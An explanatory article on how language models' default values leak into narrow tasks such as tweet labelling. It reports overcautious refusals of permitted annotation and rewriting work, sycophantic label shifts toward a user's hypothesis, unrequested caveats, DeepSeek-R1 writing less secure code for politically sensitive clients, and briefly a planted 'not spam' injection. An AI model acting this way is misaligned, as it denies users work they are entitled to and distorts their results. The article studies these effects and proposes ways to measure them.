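# How a language model's default values affect classification and other narrow analytic tasks

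## What default values are and how they can enter a narrow task

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Most people use them for conversation, but researchers and companies also use them to label, score or briefly summarise thousands of tweets, reviews or complaints. Annotation means attaching labels or scores to texts so that somebody can count or analyse them. People used to do nearly all of it by hand, and human labels are still the standard for comparison. A gold label is the human label that a study treats as correct. A narrow analytic task is one with a fixed question and a limited form of answer. The models that do these tasks have usually been trained to be careful and pleasant in conversation, and that training may also affect their answers on narrow tasks.

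A political scientist might ask a model to label each of 5,000 tweets about abortion as "against", "favour" or "none". An invented example of such a tweet is "Every child deserves a birthday." Most annotators who know the American debate would label it "against".

The model might shift the label to "none" because the tweet never mentions abortion and a neutral answer seems cautious. If it does this more often to implied opposition than to implied support, her count will understate opposition, and she won't be able to tell from the output.

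The model may also give the correct label, "against", but add an unrequested comment that abortion is a sensitive subject on which people hold sincere views. A script that expects one word may then fail to parse the answer and drop the row. Such a comment does more harm in a summary, because a reader cannot easily tell it from the content of the original text.

When a model refuses to label a tweet, the researcher loses that row. If it refuses to label tweets that abuse women or threaten doctors, she loses the most hostile tweets, and the remaining data is milder than what she collected.

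Finally, the model may shift its answers toward what she seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, if her prompt mentions that she is studying the rise of anti-abortion hostility, it may start labeling borderline tweets "against". This is probably the hardest of these problems to catch, because the results match what she expected.

All four are forms of leakage, meaning that default values affect the output of a task whose instructions do not ask for them. Default values are the priorities a model applies when no instruction in the task calls for them. They can come from training or from instructions that a developer or deployer has put before the user's message. They include political leanings, but also caution, tact, a preference for balance and a wish to please. Many of these are useful in a conversation with a worried teenager but have no obvious role in assigning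 labels.

### Where the defaults come from

A model first learns to predict text. From this it learns which words tend to appear with which opinions and how different groups of writers describe one another. At this stage it can continue a document, but it does not yet work well as an assistant.

Post-training comes next, and teaches a model to follow instructions and to prefer some answers over others. Typically, the model produces several answers to the same request, people (or another model that imitates their judgments) pick the better ones, and further training makes similar answers more likely. The people are often judging chat responses. If they favour tactful, balanced answers that agree with the user, the model can learn tact, balance and agreement as general habits.

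OpenAI had a reasoning model, the "Model Spec Ranker", rank answers by how well they fitted the company's written rules of behaviour. Although the prompt told the model simply to apply the rules, OpenAI warned that earlier training on human preferences "likely influences its interpretation of expected behavior", and that the ranking would depend on which model did the work. OpenAI was describing something very close to leakage, though it was making an informed guess and had not measured the effect.

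Sycophancy, a model's tendency to try to please the user, has been measured in some conversations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on chats in which people sought personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which Anthropic presented as exceptions. The people in these chats weren't asking the model to label anything, so the figures establish that sycophancy occurs in conversation, but not whether it also affects annotation.

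Developers also write down the behaviour they are aiming for, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. The newsletter Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* described the document as the company's goals for a model before a training run starts, and said it finally lets outsiders tell whether a strange behaviour is intended or a side effect. This also matters to a labeller, because a caveat the developer wanted may need a different fix from one that arose by accident.

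The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers cannot override anything at the root or system level. The Spec's defaults at the developer and user levels hold until someone with enough authority explicitly overrides them. Even a hint from context can override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI argues for having defaults because a model that had to derive each choice from general principles on the spot would be less predictable.

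Some of these defaults are values in the ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI wants the model to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness, the pursuit of truth and the flourishing of humanity. The company calls such assumptions "implicit biases" and says they must never override instructions. But if the political scientist's instructions are vague about how to classify a tweet, the model has to decide on some other basis, which may include its defaults.

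The last source is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or deployer places before the user's message, often without the user seeing them. OpenAI distinguishes "system" messages, which it writes itself, from "developer" messages, which come from whoever builds the application, but the term "system prompt" ordinarily covers both. A system prompt can change a model's manner without new training. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to an entry in its *Model Release Notes* titled "Personality System Prompt Update".

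### What the person running the job can see and change

She cannot see or change the training text and preference judgments behind a commercial model, so her only real option there is to pick another model. She could choose an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes, and train it further herself. OpenAI released two in August 2025 for teams that want to customise their own. She can read the Model Spec but cannot edit it, although she can use her own prompt to override anything OpenAI has placed at user or guideline level.

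How much of the system prompt she writes or sees depends largely on how she reaches the model. If her script calls it through the API, the interface for developers, she writes the developer message herself. OpenAI may still insert its own system messages, and it concedes that developers may not know these exist or what they contain. If she pastes tweets into ChatGPT or buys a labelling tool from a vendor, other people have written instructions that come before hers, and she typically won't see them.

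She can't get around this by asking the model. In one of the Spec's examples, a hidden message forbids the word "delve", and the model is supposed to decline to confirm or deny this when a user asks about it. She gets only the label "none" for the tweet, and she can't always read the reasoning behind a label. Some of OpenAI's models write out a hidden chain of thought before they answer, and the company shows users at most a summary of it.

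### What developers say should happen

A root-level section of OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec requires the model to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse text the user has supplied, even when the output would ordinarily count as restricted or sensitive. The covered tasks include summarising and classifying, and OpenAI names content moderation and annotation among the legitimate uses. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has a harmful text gains almost nothing dangerous from a label on it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, shows that the rule was already in place then.

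A model that refuses to label a tweet just because it is abusive is departing from its developer's written policy. That policy covers only text that the user includes directly, not links to tweets, and other policies still apply. OpenAI also reserves the right to block particular requests at the system level, so a refusal may come from a filter around the model and not be evidence of the model's own defaults.

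The section on fairness comes closest to a rule about labels and scores that shift. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem from 1 to 5. The proof is by a student called Mike, and the model gives it a 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The model should give it a 5 again, and a 4.5 would be a violation. The example is small but structured like a good experiment, since only the name differs between the two requests.

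The best-known default is the objective point of view. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the default behaviours in the first version, from 2024, alongside "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". In the 2025 version, it is a user-level default. The model should generally respond to contested moral questions with context and varying perspectives, without taking a stance, but it should plainly say no when asked whether slavery should be legal.

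This default covers how the model itself presents a subject, and does not require it to label a tweet neutral. But a model that has learned in conversation to take no stance on abortion might also report that a tweet about abortion takes no stance, even when its author does. Comparing models' labels with human labels can show whether this happens.

OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. In one example, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person in order to stop a nuclear war, and demands only "Yes" or "No". OpenAI treats "Yes" as the correct answer, and counts both "No" and a paragraph on the question's complexity as violations. It discourages moralising too. A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should receive the plan without a preliminary list of ethical questions. The release notes for March 2026 describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that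 cut unnecessary caveats, which suggests that the model had been adding them.

OpenAI published a newer version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values (faithfulness to human intent, reduction of harm, honesty, human agency and care) and without most of the detailed guidance on style. Objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The blogger thezvi quotes the accompanying example in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of federal agencies. The good answer reports what supporters and critics say, while the bad one opens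 by saying that the conservative majority made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

Applied to annotation, this would forbid the model to tip borderline tweets toward the political scientist's hypothesis. But the same revision also leaves some room for assumptions about the user, because faithfulness to intent means working out what people want and value, beyond their literal words. In Infobae's example of someone comparing job offers, the model may apply priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. That condition is sensible in a chat, but a one-word label leaves no room to state assumptions. If the model guesses what the political scientist means by "against" and prints only the label, she can't see that it guessed.

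Anthropic's counterpart is its constitution for Claude. According to thezvi, OpenAI sets principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and the latest revision has, if anything, widened the gap. A rule about classifying user-supplied text is easy to check against a transcript. Good character should presumably be present in everything a model does, including labelling, but it is harder to say in advance how it should affect the labels.

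These are all aims. OpenAI said in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the same admission about the version of October 2026. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* tested the company's models for political objectivity with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The models stayed near-objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, mostly by voicing personal opinions, covering the sides unevenly or escalating the user's language. The evaluation was not independent. Its prompts were also meant to mirror everyday use, so it does not show whether a furious tweet in a labelling job has the same effect as a furious question from a user.

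In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages developers who build on its API, such as the vendor of a labelling tool, to follow the same principle but does not require them to.

### Telling leakage from other faults

A wrong label can be an ordinary mistake rather than leakage. Models misread sarcasm, miss slang and lose track of who is quoting whom. When such mistakes fall in all directions, they add noise to the results without biasing them. Models can also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a single flipped label is very weak evidence of leakage. She would have to repeat the run to learn how much the labels vary with the same prompt.

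A model's output shows leakage if it changes in a consistent direction and does so for a reason that the task instructions do not contain. A consistent change is not enough, because ignorance can also cause one. For example, a model that does not know a slogan popular among opponents of abortion might mark every tweet that uses it as "none", which would skew the count in one direction. To show leakage, a researcher would need to hold the tweet fixed and vary something that should not matter, such as the author's name or the stated purpose of the study. Error rates and prevalence (the share of tweets that belong to each class) can reveal a skew but seldom explain it.

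The reason must also lie in the model's priorities or in a prompt that sets them. A tweet may contain a line telling language models how to classify it. In a similar example from OpenAI, a comment advertising a cryptocurrency includes a note to language models that it is "definitely not spam", and the classifier should still answer YES to spam. A model that is fooled has followed instructions in the text it was classifying, which is a security problem rather than leakage. Product changes can also look like leakage. In early 2026 OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT, in one setting by accident, and restored that setting on 4 February. Labels from January and March might differ for that reason alone.

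A model's stated opinions may not match how it labels text. The Spec accepts "I don't have any opinions on that" as a reply to a question about affirmative action, but a model that gives this reply might still favor one side when labeling tweets on the subject. A model could also lean left on a questionnaire and sort tweets without favoring either side. Opinion tests can show that a default exists, but detecting leakage into a task requires examining the labels.

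Fault is harder to assign when the instructions are incomplete. If the codebook, the written guide for annotators, requires "none" whenever a stance is only implied, a model that labels the birthday tweet "none" is following instructions. If the codebook doesn't cover implied stances, any annotator, human or machine, has to rely on some priority of their own, so the fault is partly in the codebook. But a human team would probably argue about the birthday tweet and add a line to the guide, whereas a model can apply its own unstated rule to all 5,000 tweets, skewing the labels in one direction enough to change the count.

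## Cases seen in deployed systems

The cases below come from chat, coding, summarising and rewriting, and none involves labelling. The cause is much more certain in some cases than in others.

### Grok and a changed system prompt

On 14 May 2025 a baseball podcast asked Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics. Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Another user asked Grok to confirm the salary of the player Max Scherzer, and the reply, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, discussed whether a "white genocide" was under way in South Africa. Euronews (2025) reported similar replies to questions about video games and the return of the HBO name.

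The episode lasted a few hours. xAI then said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its prompt review process and promised further checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

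This case has the clearest cause of all those here. The behaviour started and stopped abruptly, as one would expect if somebody had edited a prompt and somebody else had reversed the edit. However, the explanation comes from xAI itself. Before the company published it, Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, had asked Grok why it was doing this, and Grok attributed the behaviour to an instruction from xAI. Its answer was consistent with the company's later account, but a chatbot can give a plausible explanation of its own behaviour whether or not it has access to the cause.

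Platformer reports that many of the replies were deleted, so outsiders can no longer determine what share went wrong.

A second episode shows how hard such explanations are to check. In July 2025 Grok posted Nazi references, in some cases without prompting. Musk said the bot had been too compliant with users. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the Grok team later blamed an update to code that fed into the system. The team also quoted a line from the system prompt telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison looked for that line in xAI's published prompt history, and it wasn't there. xAI is unusual in publishing its prompts, but even a careful reader of them could not have predicted this behavior.

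### Code that got worse when the client was Tibetan

The American security company CrowdStrike found a case in which the effect appeared without any instruction asking for it. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The testers wrote 50 coding tasks and a system prompt telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added details irrelevant to the code, naming a client, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran every task five times with each of the 121 versions of the prompt, including the plain one, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

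With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which slightly overstates the relative increase of 43% (8.2 percentage points).

Fifty tasks run five times each give 250 answers per version, so the gap is about 20 programs. On a rough calculation, a few of the 120 altered prompts would show a gap that large by chance even if none had any effect. But CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. All three subjects are sensitive for the Chinese government, and that pattern would not be expected by chance.

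The scores are somewhat uncertain because another language model graded the code. That model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when checked against a person's grades for 85 of the same answers. Its errors would distort the comparison only if it graded code more harshly when a sensitive name appeared in it.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the testers could read what preceded each refusal. The model would plan the code in detail, sometimes after noting that Falun Gong was sensitive and that helping might be against policies, then print a one-line apology and stop. CrowdStrike ran the bare model, without the filters that DeepSeek may place around its app or API, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

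The cause of the insecure code is less certain. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine it, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage anyone. It guesses that training for loyalty to Communist Party values taught the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association made its code worse. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training emergent misalignment. The model might instead have picked up the association from ordinary text, in which case no value caused the insecure code. The refusals are leakage by any reasonable reading, but the insecure code is leakage only if something like CrowdStrike's guess is right.

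This kind of drop in quality would be much harder to notice in annotation than in code. A security engineer can inspect a program and find a missing password check, but if a model classifies complaints from Tibetan customers slightly less accurately than the rest, every label it outputs is still one of the allowed categories.

### Summaries that shift the tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) had four models summarise media interviews and Amazon product reviews, and compared the framing of each summary with that of its source. The framing changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases for most of the models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama, and in 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. When summarising reviews, the models tended to play down positive sentiment.

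If a reviewer writes that a kettle has changed her life and a model writes in its summary that she found it useful, a retailer that scores thousands of such summaries would underestimate how pleased its customers are. The change looks like a pull toward neutral wording, but it may also be what happens when anyone shortens a long, enthusiastic text. Phi-3-mini's rate was more than twice that of the others, which suggests that lack of skill accounts for some of the change. All of these models are old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

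*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured how often news summaries from 27 models framed a story through selective emphasis or omission, and compared this with summaries written by people, who also choose what to stress. The models' rates were often higher, particularly on science and public health. These rates were based on annotations made by models, which Pastorino and Moosavi checked against a set that included 320 expert-labelled examples, with a kappa of 0.61 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

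Pastorino and Moosavi's rates measure how often framing is present, but not its direction. A high rate on public health could come from extra caution, a tendency toward dramatic openings, or both. The rates also varied with how developers had trained the models, so training may play a role, but the cause remains unknown.

### Refusals, caveats and missing answers

Cases where refusals or caveats disrupted labelling jobs are poorly documented, and the closest evidence comes from rewriting tasks. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to detoxify hateful posts, meaning to rewrite them without the abuse. Refusing makes little sense here, because the user wants a less harmful version of a text they already have. Refusal rates ranged from 3.7% to 20.1% on the ParaDetox dataset and from 2.7% to 16.9% on Davidson. They were higher on HateXplain,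 where GPT-3.5 refused 19.4% of requests, Mistral 26.4% and Mixtral 32.5%.

Mixtral also had the lowest refusal rate on ParaDetox, 3.7%, but it refused almost nine times as often on the same kind of task with HateXplain. HateXplain contains many more names of social groups, and the paper's explanation is that such names lead models to overestimate harm. If that is right and also applies to labelling, the rows missing because of refusals would be concentrated among posts about particular groups. A researcher who dropped those rows would get a distorted picture of who receives abuse.

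The percentages for rewriting posts probably don't apply to labeling them. A model may well refuse less often when it only has to produce a single word than when it has to write a new version of the post.

Counting refusals also takes care. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models edited posts that people had written, and refused to edit some of the hateful ones. Searching the replies for stock phrases identified refusals less well than asking another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whether each reply was a refusal. The researchers asked twice and counted a refusal if either answer was yes. Refusals are easier to detect in labelling tasks, because a script can flag any reply not on the list of permitted labels.

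That check would also catch blank replies, which can be mistaken for refusals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,952 blank replies to 148,302 writing requests sent in Swedish to six models. The interface had reported each blank as a success, so the team discovered them only in a later audit. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 1,720 of them, and all but one of those carried a code showing that the reply had reached its length limit. The model most likely used up its allowance before it produced any visible text, though CrowdStrike's findings might lead readers to suspect political censorship. Actual refusals made up 2.9% of DeepSeek's remaining replies and 0.9% across all six models. Counting the blanks as refusals would have more than tripled DeepSeek's rate.

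There is even less evidence on unrequested caveats. Grok's answer about Henderson was correct but included an unwanted addition, and it came from a tampered prompt. OpenAI decided to cut unnecessary caveats from one of its models, but that decision concerned chat rather than narrow analytic tasks.

### Two large tests of political writing in 2026

A single incident is weak evidence of how a model usually leans, and two large studies in 2026 tried to measure this more broadly. In June the Washington Post put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided, giving only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative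 principles, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

Bruinsma and colleagues, a team led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reached a milder conclusion. The university titled its account of the study *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The sixth is Grok. The team combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from questionnaires that help Swedish voters choose a party, with 77 kinds of writing task, such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one asking for support and one asking for opposition. A model then sorted the resulting texts into five grades, from purely supportive through neutral to purely opposed, with refusals as a separate class. The paper is a preliminary draft not yet published in a journal.

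Five developers had a model in both studies. For the Swedish study, the table shows the number of proposals for which at least half of the texts a model wrote in response to neutral requests fell into one class.

| Developer | Washington Post: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Swedish study: proposals with mostly neutral text (of 107) | Swedish study: proposals with mostly one-sided support (of 107) |
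|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% (GPT-5.5) | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 (V4 Pro) | 38 |
| Anthropic | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 31 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 21 |
| xAI | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 (Grok 4.3) | 50 |
| Google | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 27 |

OpenAI's model is the most one-sided in one study and by far the most neutral in the other. Different model versions are unlikely to explain all of this difference. "Support" in the last column means agreement with the proposal as worded, whether that is a meat tax or prison sentences for children, so it doesn't show whether a model leans left or right.

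Much of the difference probably comes from the task. The Post's system prompt limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, while the Swedish team allowed 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, repeated the Post's test and got similar results. Without the word limit, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 62%. Without the rest of the system prompt, which also asked for 9th-grade language and no title for "the essay", it fell to 34%. The author suspects that the word "essay" led the model to argue one side, though that effect was within the margin of error.

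The replication's author then dropped questions on which one side's supposed answer was a fringe view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. After that, 15.8% of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only. The same steps reduced Claude Opus 4.8's share from 38% to zero. Unlike changing the prompt, dropping questions changes what the test covers and doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but the objection to the Post's choice of questions is fair.

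These results don't show that the models are unbiased, because a model can mention both sides and still favour the same one every time, as a reader pointed out under the replication. When models scored the answers for any leftward preference, they found one in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. The scoring rule therefore matters about as much as the prompt. The Post's samples were also small. The replication compared one model's judgments with 180 of the newspaper's labels, which would be 30 answers per model, so Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% would differ by a single answer.

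Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that American respondents saw the answers from OpenAI's models as furthest left and those from xAI's as next, while DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In the Post's test, DeepSeek came second and Grok near the bottom. The two tests probably used different model versions, but they also measured different things, because an answer can contain one side's arguments without seeming slanted to a reader.

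Political labels also depend on the country, so the same text could count as left-wing in the United States and centrist in Sweden. GPT-5.5's answers in the Post's test favoured positions including higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, which are left-wing demands in the United States but fairly ordinary ones in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

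The Swedish study also measured distance from the parties on a scale that treated models and parties differently. It scored each model on each proposal from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), with neutral text counting as 0, but parties could score only −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote only balanced text would therefore be 1 or 2 points from every party on every proposal, and the closest party would be the one with the mildest answers, whichever side it took. All six models came out numerically closest to the Social Democrats. The scale accounts for some of that middle position, and no difference between parties was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

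Grok differs from the other models by more than the scale can explain. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero. Its answers opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), while the others' supported one (+0.83 on average). In the Post's test, its answers on trans rights were also exclusively right-leaning. Moa Johansson of the Swedish team connects this with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views, and The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention on certain topics. Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither is based on evidence from Grok's training or prompts.

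### Why neither study shows how the models label

In both studies, the models wrote about politics themselves. Neither study tested whether a model could identify the views of a tweet's author, so neither had correct labels to measure errors against. A model's own opinions need not match the labels it assigns.

In the replication, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, classified the answers that the Post had collected as left or right, and its labels matched the newspaper's on 178 of 180. Whatever the model's own leanings are, they barely affected its sorting. This is a small hint that a model's political leanings can be separate from how it classifies political arguments. The answers were at most 30 words long, though, and probably easy to sort.

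The Swedish study's main finding depends much more heavily on a model's labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified all 146,350 usable texts, and the team had not finished its planned human check of 540 of them. If Gemini overuses the neutral class, all six models will look more balanced than they are.

When models in the Swedish study were asked to argue for a proposal, on average between 83% and 93% of each model's texts did so. When they were asked to argue against it, at least 97% did. The models fell back on their defaults when the request left the direction open, but mostly followed the request when it specified one. This is mildly encouraging for someone using a model to classify texts, who can't tell it which label to choose but can tell it how to treat an implied stance.

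### What cases can and cannot establish

DeepSeek-R1's refusals and Grok's baseball answer are both well documented, and either is enough to establish that leakage happens. Neither helps a researcher estimate how many of her 5,000 labels are wrong. The cases that reach the press are the conspicuous ones, because people notice a chatbot that brings up South Africa in reply to a question about baseball, but are much less likely to notice a labeller that puts 3% too many tweets under "none".

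The known causes are skewed in a similar way, and system prompts probably make up a larger share of the explained cases than of all cases. A change to a system prompt happens at a specific time, so the company can find it, reverse it and announce it. An effect of training can't be traced to a specific time, and outsiders can seldom isolate one unless they can run the bare model, as CrowdStrike did.

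## How the drift in outputs is measured

Researchers use the word "drift" for three comparisons. A political scientist who uses a model to label tweets could compare its labels with gold labels to learn how often the model is wrong and in which direction. She could give the same model two differently worded prompts and see how many labels change. Or she could run the same tweets through successive versions of the model to find out whether she can compare a count from March with one from September.

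These comparisons can give conflicting results. A model that answered "none" for every tweet would look perfectly stable across prompts but miss every tweet opposing abortion. None of these comparisons shows on its own that default values cause the drift. To find out whether a particular irrelevant cue is responsible, a researcher needs a paired test, which changes only that cue.

### Scoring labels against gold labels

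Accuracy is the share of the model's labels that match the gold labels. It is easy to understand but misleading when one class is rare. If 5% of tweets are hateful, a model that labels every tweet harmless is 95% accurate even though it finds no hate speech.

Macro-F1 partly fixes this by averaging the F1 scores of all the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A class's F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses members of the class or wrongly assigns other items to it. The model that labels every tweet harmless gets an F1 of 0 for hateful tweets and about 0.97 for harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

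Neither number gives the direction of the errors. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) measures direction with the false benign rate (FBR), the share of harmful items that the model labels harmless, and the false alarm rate (FAR), the share of harmless items that it labels harmful. A high FBR with a low FAR means the model uses the harmful label too rarely, which Kotte calls leniency bias. The opposite pattern is overcorrection. A researcher can calculate the same rates for tweets about abortion by treating "against" as the class of interest and grouping "favour" with "none".

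In the table, hits are members of a class that the model labels correctly, misses are members it puts elsewhere, and false alarms are non-members it puts in the class. The last three measures compare an old prompt with a new one.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all labels | How often the model matches the gold labels |
| F1 for one class | 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) | How well the model finds the class without over-using it |
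| Macro-F1 | sum of the F1 scores ÷ number of classes | Average performance, with every class counting equally |
| FBR | harmful items labelled harmless ÷ all harmful items | How much of the harmful material the model misses |
| FAR | harmless items labelled harmful ÷ all harmless items | How much harmless material the model wrongly flags |
| Prevalence error | estimated prevalence − true prevalence | How far the total is off, and in which direction |
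| Change rate | labels that differ between the prompts ÷ all labels | How much the new prompt alters |
| Rescue rate | wrong labels that the new prompt corrects ÷ all labels wrong under the old prompt | How many mistakes the new prompt fixes |
| Corruption rate | right labels that the new prompt spoils ÷ all labels right under the old prompt | How much good work the new prompt undoes |

Kotte's formula for prevalence error drops the sign, which is needed to detect a lean in one direction. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) keeps the sign and calls the signed error "prediction bias".

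### How wrong labels can add up to a correct total

Suppose that a share p of the tweets in a collection is truly hateful. The model misses a fraction of them equal to the FBR, so it correctly labels p(1 − FBR) of the collection as hateful. The harmless tweets make up the remaining 1 − p, and the model wrongly flags a fraction of those equal to the FAR, which adds (1 − p)FAR. The share that the model labels hateful is therefore:

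estimated prevalence = p(1 − FBR) + (1 − p)FAR

Kotte's results for Zephyr, a small open-weight model, show how a correct total can hide individual errors. The gold labels marked 215 of the 500 test tweets (43%) as hateful and 285 as harmless. Zephyr's FBR was 0.316, so it missed about 68 hateful tweets. Its FAR was 0.239, so it flagged about 68 harmless ones. These errors cancel in the total, so Zephyr labels 215 tweets hateful, the correct number, even though 136 of its labels are wrong.

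A researcher who checked only the total would have no reason to doubt the model. She could see there was a problem from the accuracy of about 73% or the macro-F1 of 0.72, but she would need the two error rates to see why the total still came out right.

The estimate came out right because of the share of hateful tweets in this collection. The errors cancel only where the true prevalence equals FAR ÷ (FAR + FBR), which for Zephyr is 43%. If only 10% of the tweets are hateful and the error rates stay the same, the estimate is 0.10 × 0.684 + 0.90 × 0.239, or about 28%, nearly three times the true share. Because most of the tweets are then harmless, false alarms far outnumber missed hateful tweets, and only about a quarter of the flagged tweets are hateful.

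Accuracy is slightly higher, at 75% rather than 73%, on the collection where the model's headline figure is badly wrong.

This calculation assumes that error rates are the same across collections, which may not be true. A collection full of coded insults would probably have a higher FBR than one full of open slurs. If the rates are the same, a researcher can also invert the formula to correct an estimate.

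### Comparing two prompts

Rescue and corruption rates require gold labels, but a change rate doesn't, because it only counts labels that differ. Researchers should report rescue and corruption rates together, since a prompt that fixes many mistakes may also turn many correct answers into wrong ones.

Casanova and colleagues had models detect toxic posts, first giving them only the name of the task, then adding various definitions, including some borrowed from other datasets. With a definition of hate speech from a Twitter dataset, Mistral-Small-24B had a high rescue rate of 73.7%, but also a corruption rate of 21.0%.

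The model's average accuracy before the change was 78%. By a rough calculation from these averages, 22 of every 100 labels start out wrong, and the new prompt corrects 16 of them but makes 16 of the 78 correct labels wrong. About a third of the labels therefore change, while accuracy stays almost the same. If the corrected posts are mostly about one group and the newly mislabeled posts mostly about another, a comparison between the groups could change completely.

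On a yes-or-no task, every changed label is either a rescue (wrong to right) or a corruption (right to wrong). With three labels, a model can also replace one wrong label with another, for example by changing an "against" tweet's label from "favour" to "none". The change rate includes such changes, but the rescue and corruption rates do not.

### The paired test

In a paired test, a researcher makes two copies of each item, changes one detail that should not matter, and holds everything else fixed, including the instructions, model version and settings. OpenAI's example of Mike's and Maria's proofs and CrowdStrike's coding tasks both have this form. Because each item is compared with itself, the researcher doesn't need to balance hard and easy items between two groups. Gold labels aren't needed because both copies should receive the same label, whatever the right one is.

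Measuring drift requires checking which way the labels changed as well as how many changed. If a political scientist has a model label 200 tweets with and without a sentence in the prompt saying that she studies anti-abortion hostility, and 30 labels differ, the change rate is 15% whichever way they moved. If 15 move toward "against" and 15 move away from it, there is no sign of a directional shift. If 27 move toward "against" and 3 move away, her count of opposition rises by 24 tweets. A split at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 100,000 tries if each changed label were equally likely to go either way.

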